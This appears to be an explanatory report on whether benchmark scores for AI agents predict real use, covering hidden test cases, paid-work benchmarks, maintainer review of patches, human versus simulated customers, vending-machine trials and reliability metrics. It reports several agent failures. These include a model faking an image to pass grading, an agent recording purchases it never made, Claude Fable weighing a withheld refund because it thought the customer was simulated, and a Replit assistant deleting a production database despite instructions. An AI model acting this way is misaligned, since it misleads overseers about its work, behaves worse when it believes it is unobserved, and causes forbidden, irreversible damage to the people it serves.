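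On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, fourteen models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with a correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points lower on the hidden cases. It would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if the benchmark had graded agents on the provided cases.

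Scores dropped more when the hidden cases differed more from the visible ones. The drop averaged 10.6 points when both sets were of the same kind and 23.8 points when they differed by design. On two tasks that required models to work on unfamiliar machines or in unfamiliar regions, it was about 70 points. When the agents were asked to forecast their hidden scores from the records of their runs, they guessed 21 points too high on average.

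The drop applies to what the agents built, which is somewhat different from their ability to take on a new job. If an agent writes a program to sort invoices and checks it against last month's, the program may fail on next month's. A company probably causes a similar drop when it adjusts an agent's instructions until the agent passes the trial cases. The best model in OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6%, but the absolute scores don't represent ordinary engineering because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a frontier agent already did well.

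Results carried over less well in an industrial maintenance contest in which 149 teams built agents. The organisers compared rankings on public tasks with rankings on hidden ones. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track. The second figure is very imprecise, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.45, is low.

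Differences in how widely the competitors' scores were spread probably explain much of the contrast with OWE-Bench. The models in OWE-Bench scored anywhere from 1% to 55%, so a drop of ten or twenty points could hardly change their ranking. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, so a small change could move a team several places. A ranking can help a buyer rule out weak agents but still be useless for choosing among three strong ones, which is much the same problem the contest's organisers faced.

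### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

In June 2026, Patel and colleagues proposed that leaderboards should reward predictive validity, which is how well results on one set of tasks forecast results on tasks not used to produce them. They suggest three tests, each harsher than the last:

- Hold back a random share of the tasks and see whether the ranking on the rest predicts the ranking on them.
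- Hold back a whole type of equipment, for example by ranking agents on chillers and then testing them on hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the tasks, rename the machines or add irrelevant details, none of which should matter to an agent that understands the problem.

They would then combine average performance and stability in one formula:

PV = α × average score − β × variation in rank across the tests − γ × spread of scores across tasks

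The weights α, β and γ would come from data. Patel and colleagues also specify results that would count against their argument. For instance, if rankings on the original and new tasks correlate at 0.85 or more in most of the tests, they would accept that there is no problem to solve.

When they published the proposal, they had not run this experiment, chosen the weights, or tried the method outside industrial maintenance. They also had no data linking a ranking to results in deployment, such as how often operators override the agent. Much of their evidence comes from 14 unpublished studies that extend the same benchmark.

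The formula also has problems that an experiment may not fix. An agent that climbs from tenth place to first on unfamiliar tasks loses as many points for unstable rank as one that falls from first to tenth. The spread term uses the range of the middle half of the scores, so on pass-or-fail tasks it is 1 for an agent that passes half of them and 0 for an agent that passes almost none.

The three tests are useful without the formula. For each type of task it holds back, a leaderboard could publish the rank correlation and the average change in score. The rank correlation would help a buyer compare agents, and the average change would give some idea of how much to discount a score before trusting it on new work.

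### Four benchmarks of paid work

Another response to narrow benchmarks is to build broad ones. Four recent benchmarks test agents on work that people do for pay, and the best reported scores on each range from about 16% to 74%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the score counts | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects, mostly design, video and other multimedia | Projects where human judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
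| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Comparisons in which experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's or call it a tie | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Tasks that pass an AI grader with a list of required facts | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional workflows from more than 300 experts | Tasks passed | 24.0%, GPT-5.5, 2026 |

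The GDPval and APEX-Agents scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for Epoch AI. These scores are for older models than the other two scores, so newer agents would probably do better. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports the results of the fourth benchmark, which the University of California, Berkeley helped create. Many models passed none of that benchmark's hardest tasks.

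The Remote Labor Index has changed the most. Its best score was 2.5% at launch in October 2025. In July 2026, The Decoder and other outlets reported 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 新智元. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or 38 of all 240 projects.

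Part of this rise comes from changes other than better models. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. The Center for AI Safety doesn't separate the effect of these changes from that of the models. Its July results do show a large difference between models under similar conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50.

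### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. In both benchmarks, people compare the agent's work with a professional's, so differences in grading are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 70 points. The tasks, however, are very different. A typical GDPval task is to produce a report or a spreadsheet. A Remote Labor Index project might involve making a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, which requires design software that agents operate poorly.

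The time a task takes people is a weak guide to how well agents will do it. Agents did much worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents tasks took people two hours on average and GDPval tasks took seven. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people 29 hours on average, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on them didn't fall as the human working time rose. Agents could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

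Scores also depend on how a benchmark's makers choose and present its tasks. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks revised them to be harder for AI models and placed the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, whereas GDPval supplies only the files a task needs. Brand and Burnham suspect that the APEX-Agents scaffold lowered scores further because it made agents manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage software that the models already know how to use.

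The choice of grader can change a score almost threefold. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it was malformed. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. APEX-Agents also uses an AI grader, but it checks answers for specific facts, which is easier than judging a design.

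The ranking of agents differs across these benchmarks. GPT-5.5 came first on Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%, two percentage points ahead of Fable 5. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5. Different budgets may explain some of this, but the kind of work probably matters more, so a design studio and a law firm could reasonably choose different agents.

None of the four scores estimates the share of paid work that agents can do. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, and GDPval has 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, regardless of how many people work in each. A company whose work closely resembles the tasks behind one of these scores can use that score as a starting point. For other companies, the spread from 16% to 74% mainly shows that they can learn little about their own work from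 a single score.

### From tasks to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval or APEX-Agents wouldn't show that an agent can do a whole job. In all three, the agent receives one complete set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. An employee also has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, respond to feedback and keep the company's policies in mind. Brand and Burnham expect that when agents score highly, people will spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers now do.

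The first half of this argument is sound. A test that leaves out part of a job can't show that an agent can do that part. For many occupations the missing part is large, since few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that only 8.5% of tasks draw on more than three fields of work, and that agents' success rates fall sharply as software tasks involve more steps.

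The prediction about assistants doesn't follow from the design of the tests. If a benchmark never lets an agent ask a client a question, a high score doesn't show whether the agent would ask excellent questions or none at all. Brand and Burnham base the prediction on the comparison with programming, which is reasonable evidence about 2026 but doesn't show how long the pattern will last.

Freelance work is the hardest case for Brand and Burnham's argument, because a freelancer often receives a brief, works alone and delivers files, so a Remote Labor Index project is close to the whole job. They accept that tidy instructions are more realistic there. But the freelancers who assembled the projects supplied complete instructions and materials, and reviewers checked that nothing was missing. The benchmark starts after someone has won the client and settled what the client wanted. A score of 100%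 would show that agents can carry out such commissions, which is most of the paid hours, but not that they can do this earlier work.

An agent that does only part of a job can still change how many people an employer needs. Suppose self-contained tasks take up 60% of an accountant's hours and an agent does all of them without supervision. The accountant then spends only 40% as long on each client and can serve two and a half times as many. If the number of clients stays the same, the firm needs only 40% as many accountants. Time spent checking the agent's work would reduce the effect.

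Jobs can also change as agents come into use. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that clients are combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the study still suggests that a list of today's tasks may be a poor description of the job in two years, however well agents score on those tasks.

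Benchmark makers could test the disputed step directly by giving an agent the client's first message instead of the finished brief, letting it question someone who knows what the client wanted, and having the client request changes to the first draft. Comparing the agent's score on this test with its score on the finished brief would show how much its success depends on someone else having defined the task.

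## Do benchmark scores hold up in real use?

An agent at work has to satisfy a person instead of a grading program, and its customers may be less patient than a benchmark's simulated ones. Both differences tend to lower its success rate. But a benchmark can also understate an agent's usefulness, because colleagues correct an agent and let it try again, which most benchmarks don't allow.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

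SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI has since dropped, counts a change to a program as correct if it passes hidden tests. In a real open-source project, a proposed change, called a pull request (PR), would also need a maintainer's approval before being merged into the official version. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026).

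METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches (code changes) by agents built on five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hidden tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as in a normal review, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

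Maintainers don't always agree on what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

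After the adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower before it. These gaps imply averages of about 58% on the tests and, after the adjustment, 33% with maintainers. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, a summary The Decoder echoed in its headline. With the adjustment, the implied averages give a slightly lower share, about 42%.

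The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's error margins leave out. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of these patches, since their own projects had merged them. That would inflate the baseline and make the agents look worse than they are. Even a gap of 16 points would be large.

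Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke another part of the program or didn't fix the problem. The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models. An untidy patch takes up some of a reviewer's time, but one that passes the tests without working may reach users.

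METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, and METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. The review was lenient about missing tests, which METR asked maintainers to overlook, but it may have been too harsh on patches that failed the hidden tests, because METR counted them all as rejections. A small check found this to be wrong for one issue in 27, though OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common among the hardest tasks.

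The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores. These results cover only five models, all released by September 2025, so they don't show whether the gap is wider or narrower for current ones.

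### When people replace simulated customers

In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave that role to 451 people and kept the agent, the 165 tasks and the grading the same. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. The researchers also tried 31 models as the customer, and the agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

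Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones because they are polite and volunteer what the agent needs. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person would only ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. People also complained when the agent made a mistake, whereas the models tended to suggest another approach.

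The participants were also playing a role, with written instructions and no money at stake, so real customers could behave differently.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks based on how often an agent built on GPT-4o completed each one in five runs with a simulated customer. They took three tasks for each possible result, from zero completions to five, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, its success rate was similar, at 45.2%.

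The gap between simulated and real results was much larger when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had completed them in simulation. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Luck probably explains part of the first difference, because tasks selected for five failures in a row tend to go better the next time, but it is a less likely explanation for the second. A company that used the simulated results to decide which requests to give the agent could therefore choose badly, even though the average was nearly right.

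Testing an agent with a single simulated customer also hides differences between groups of real customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. When Seshadri and colleagues changed the model simulating the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

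### A simulated shop and a real one

Some agents have to run a business for months, much longer than the few minutes a customer conversation takes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A formula determines what customers buy based on price, variety, weather and the day of the week, so customers never talk to the agent. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since put agents in charge of real vending machines.

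Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. Failures typically began when the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived on its expected date, tried to stock the machine too early and misread the resulting error. In one run, Sonnet decided that the business had closed and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

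In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Employees messaged the agent and talked it into discounts and free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Petersson told PYMNTS that the agent did worse than in simulation mainly because real customers could interact with it (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*).

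For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent records of its customers and what it had paid for each item. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But employees could still mislead the agent. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee was now the shop's chief executive. People had to intervene both times, and Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

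By June 2026, agents had become better at resisting manipulation. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which an Andon Labs agent bought supplies for a *Fortune* conference while about 25 journalists tried to trick it. The agent refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel paper. But when dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

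The 2025 simulation had shown a similar weakness when agents acted on false beliefs about their orders. So Vending-Bench revealed a problem that matters in real use, but it missed manipulation because its customers couldn't talk. Andon Labs has since made the simulation harsher. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version has delivery delays and suppliers who act against the agent's interests, and it draws on lessons from live businesses.

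The live shops may have had more difficult customers than an ordinary office would. Andon Labs' seven machines were at AI companies and related firms (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025), and Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make theirs misbehave, which most office workers probably wouldn't do. But people restocked the machines and rescued the agent from its mistakes, so the improved results don't show that it could have run the shop alone.

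Success with vending machines didn't carry over to a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to an Andon Labs passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. In the talk *Vending-Bench: Long-Horizon Agent Evals* (2026), Petersson says the café lost money under Google's Gemini, which also gave a customer a 99% discount. Its replacement, GPT-5.5, was harder to manipulate, but it defended the opening hours by pointing to the lack of sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times.

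Simulations can also mislead because an agent may notice that it is in one. Petersson describes a run in which Claude Fable considered withholding a refund on the grounds that a simulated customer couldn't be harmed. It might have treated a real customer better. Live tests avoid this problem, but a single incident doesn't show how often it would happen again.

Andon Labs is trying to combine the two approaches by copying a real business's records up to a certain moment and simulating what follows. In one case, an agent running a radio station had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none.

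### Second attempts and what they cost

In all of these comparisons, a benchmark made agents look better than they are in at least some respect. But the maintainer study also shows how a benchmark can make them look worse than they are. A developer whose patch is rejected for poor style reads the comments and submits a better one, and an agent could do the same, perhaps within minutes.

How much feedback from maintainers would help agents depends on how close the rejected patches were to being acceptable. METR asked maintainers to rate each patch's progress towards one they would merge. When it counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments remained about as large. Many patches therefore needed more than minor changes. The ratings don't show how quickly an agent could have fixed them using the maintainers' comments.

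Customers, too, are sometimes more satisfied than an automatic grade suggests. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures. They may have accepted a useful solution that the answer key didn't allow. But they couldn't see the company's database, so they may also have believed an agent that wrongly said it had changed a booking. Participants also rated 33% of the conversations that τ-bench had passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

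Feedback also takes people's time. If a developer spends an hour explaining and checking work that would have taken 50 minutes by hand, the agent has succeeded but saved no time. METR measured the overall effect on time in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

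That result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved time.

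METR nevertheless thinks the true speedup was probably larger. It explained in February 2026 that some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote that they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

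How far to correct for these missing tasks is a matter of judgement. METR's February 2026 progress report says recent models cause "material acceleration", a stronger claim than the trial's raw numbers alone would support. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speedup, and reaches about 20% with values deliberately chosen to favor large speedups. METR now considers the design unreliable and is looking at alternatives, such as short, intensive experiments and giving all developers the same tasks.

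People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. They also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was recording a slowdown. The trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value, but the contrast is still a good reason to treat such estimates with caution. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

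### What the Codex repository shows

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI had merged into the public code of Codex, its coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these days, up from 2% a year earlier.

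We would expect a result like this if agents are useful despite failing often. Contributors can discard bad attempts, ask for revisions and submit only what they think is good enough. A model can therefore help a team merge far more code even if maintainers would often reject its first patches.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The starting figure of 2% represents two of 101 days, and the share was 0.7% in the following quarter, so most of the increase came in 2026. The three models ranked the changes by length in almost the same order, but their estimates differed: for the median change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were double the true values, the days counted as 24 hours of work would contain 12, which a person could do without AI on a long day.

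Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Someone who adds a feature only because an agent makes it easy hasn't saved the week it would have taken to write by hand. A similar correction applies to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa argued in *Notes*, the organization's series of informal research updates, that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive, a minimum that is still far below eight times.

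The Codex data also don't show how much of the code came from agents, how many attempts people threw away or how long they spent checking the agents' work. Engineers who build a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one. The analysis is therefore evidence that skilled people can get a lot done with agents, but it provides little evidence of how an agent would do without them.

### Which difference each comparison isolates

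A company shouldn't simply subtract both 24 points for human review and 14 for human customers from an agent's score, because the figures come from different agents doing different work. The studies also differ in how much they kept the same between test and use.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | What the design can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainer study | The patches | Tests or maintainers as judges | Faults that feedback would fix from those it wouldn't |
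| Zhou and colleagues | Agent, tasks and grading | Models or people as customers | The behavior of real customers from that of people playing a role |
| METR's productivity trials | The pool of developers and their projects | Permission to use AI | The quality of the tools from developers' skill in using them |
| Vending-Bench and Project Vend | The type of business | Customers, models, tools and goods | The effect of any one of these changes |
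| Epoch AI's Codex analysis | The repository | The date | Better agents from heavier use or different choices of work |

The maintainer study and the τ-bench experiment provide the clearest evidence because each changed one main thing. The vending machines are a poor way to measure the gap between benchmark scores and real use, but they were better at revealing failures nobody had thought to test for.

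None of the five studies isolates the effect of feedback. METR suggests a study that would come closer, in which agents and people would each take a patch through repeated review until it was finished, and researchers would compare the total time. If the study also recorded the reviewers' time, it would show how many rejected patches agents could fix and whether fixing them was worth the effort.

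## What does a success rate leave out about reliability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a single success rate hides whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. The first fails on every invoice in a foreign currency, which is a tenth of the total, and never fails on the rest. The second has a 90% chance of getting any invoice right. If the company uses the first agent, it can send all foreign-currency invoices to a clerk instead, but with the second it doesn't know which invoices to send.

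One measure of this difference is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts. The agent with the blind spot has a pass^8 of 90%, because it always completes the same 90% of tasks. The erratic agent has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. If a supplier sends the same kind of invoice every month, the erratic agent will probably get at least one wrong within eight months.

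An erratic agent isn't always the worse choice. If a program can detect bad results, for instance by checking that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, the company can rerun the failures. After a second try, the erratic agent will have completed 99% of the invoices, while the other agent will still be at 90%.

### Most agents are somewhere in between

An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k, which depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Testers therefore run each task several times. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is:

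pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For an agent that succeeds at a task in five of six runs, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, because five of the 15 possible sets of four runs leave out the failed one. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these values over all tasks.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks. About 70% of its successes came from these tasks on which it never failed. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row.

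Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, only nine points behind Opus 5, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on just 17.6% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B was more erratic, completing 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its results were mixed on more than three-quarters of them. A company handing over a fixed set of tasks would get far more from Opus 5 than the averages suggest. Even 20 successes don't guarantee reliability, though, since an agent with a 97% chance of completing a task will pass all 20 runs more than half the time.

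### How errors compound

A long task can fail at any step. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the agent completes the whole task about 82% of the time (0.99^20). To complete it 99% of the time, the agent would have to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

Steps rarely fail independently. A database outage or a misread request can make many steps fail in the same run, so the same number of failed steps affects fewer runs. Suppose each of 20 steps fails in 1% of runs. Then 99% of runs succeed if the steps always fail together, about 82% if they fail independently, and 80% if no two ever fail in the same run. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for a given failure rate per step.

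The result can still be worse than 80% if the failure rate rises during the run. In Vending-Bench, agents that wrongly assumed a delivery had arrived then misread the errors that followed. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar problem with Bing Chat, which became unstable in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. A 99% success rate measured on single steps would overstate how reliable such systems are over a long run.

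Multiplying the success rates of single steps can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that one failed step ruins the task. Rabanser and colleagues caused errors such as timeouts in a fifth of tool calls, and some of these errors cleared on a retry. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 11 of 15 agents kept at least 97% of their usual success rate despite the errors. The calculation gives a useful warning about long tasks, but testers will learn more by running the whole task.

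### Easy questions, asked 16 times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered in one go and without tools, so this tests models rather than agents. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these runs to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

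The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on a stricter measure that required all 16 answers to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on every try would succeed 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that because they tended to fail consistently on the same few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try and had a pass^4 of 97.5% on individual questions, where independent failures would have given about 91.5%.

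Failures on different variants were much closer to independent. Multiplying Gemini 4 Carbon's results for four separate questions gives a predicted score of 77.4% for a whole family, close to the actual 80.5%. A model can therefore answer one question correctly every time and still fail a nearly identical one. Testers will miss this if they only repeat the same question without varying its wording and details.

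Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. A company that has a second model check an agent's work may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Visual errors caused 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families of text questions and 64% to 89% on those with images. Letting models reason for longer helped mainly with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it added 42.4 points on maths and algorithmic questions and 3.1 on vision. An agent that works only with text and databases should be more consistent than the overall figures suggest.

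These scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. Individuals working without calculators or other aids also made mistakes, answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved. The researchers didn't ask the same people again, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

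### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated success is only part of what engineers mean by reliability. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how the aviation, nuclear, car and rail industries assess their systems, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into 12 metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. New York City's chatbot for businesses lacked it when ten journalists asked the same question and got different wrong answers. One metric is outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues calculate for each task and then average:

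outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five have the same result, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. A single failure in five runs lowers the score by almost two-thirds. This formula corrects the one in the February 2026 preprint, which gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers noticed the mistake.

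The metric counts constant failure as perfect consistency. The agent with the blind spot would score 1, and the erratic one would score 0.64 over many runs. Testing each task only five times makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.20.

Robustness means that an agent keeps working when conditions change. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the instructions in the way people actually type, with abbreviations, typos and asides. Prompt robustness compares the two success rates:

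prompt robustness = success rate with reworded instructions ÷ success rate with the original ones (at most 1)

A success rate on the original tasks doesn't show how much an agent's performance drops when the wording changes. The tracker's score for this is the success rate after rewording divided by the original success rate. For example, an agent that completes 60% of tasks as originally worded and scores 0.80 completes 48% when they are reworded. Scores on the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96. Many agents lost more from rewording than from the injected technical errors.

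An agent is predictable if it can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Air Canada's chatbot gave no sign of doubt when it told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. One metric here is based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

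The agent's stated confidence is c, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The penalty for a failure is 0.81 if the agent was 90% confident and 0.36 if it was 60% confident.

An agent can score highly without being able to tell its successes from its failures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. If an agent always reported 93% confidence, its confidence would match that success rate but would be useless for deciding which cases to send to a person. None of the five agents separated its successes from its failures better than chance.

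Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that an agent follows its rules and does limited damage when it breaks them. A language model reads the record of each run and rates any violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). If a task has several violations, only the worst one counts:

harm severity score = 1 − average severity, over tasks with a violation

A score of 0.75 means that the average violation was minor, and a score near 0 means that nearly all violations were serious, whether they were rare or common. Because the score leaves out tasks without violations, a large number of harmless runs can't hide one disastrous run.

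### Why severity needs its own count

In July 2025, an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, even though its instructions explicitly forbade such changes. A success rate would count this as one failure.

Even a measure that includes severity can hide such an event if it combines severity with frequency. Rabanser and colleagues define overall risk as the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. An agent that deletes one database in 1,000 tasks and otherwise breaks no rules has a risk of 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. An agent with four minor violations in 1,000 tasks has the same risk, 0.004 × 0.25 = 0.001, though few companies would consider the two agents equally safe.

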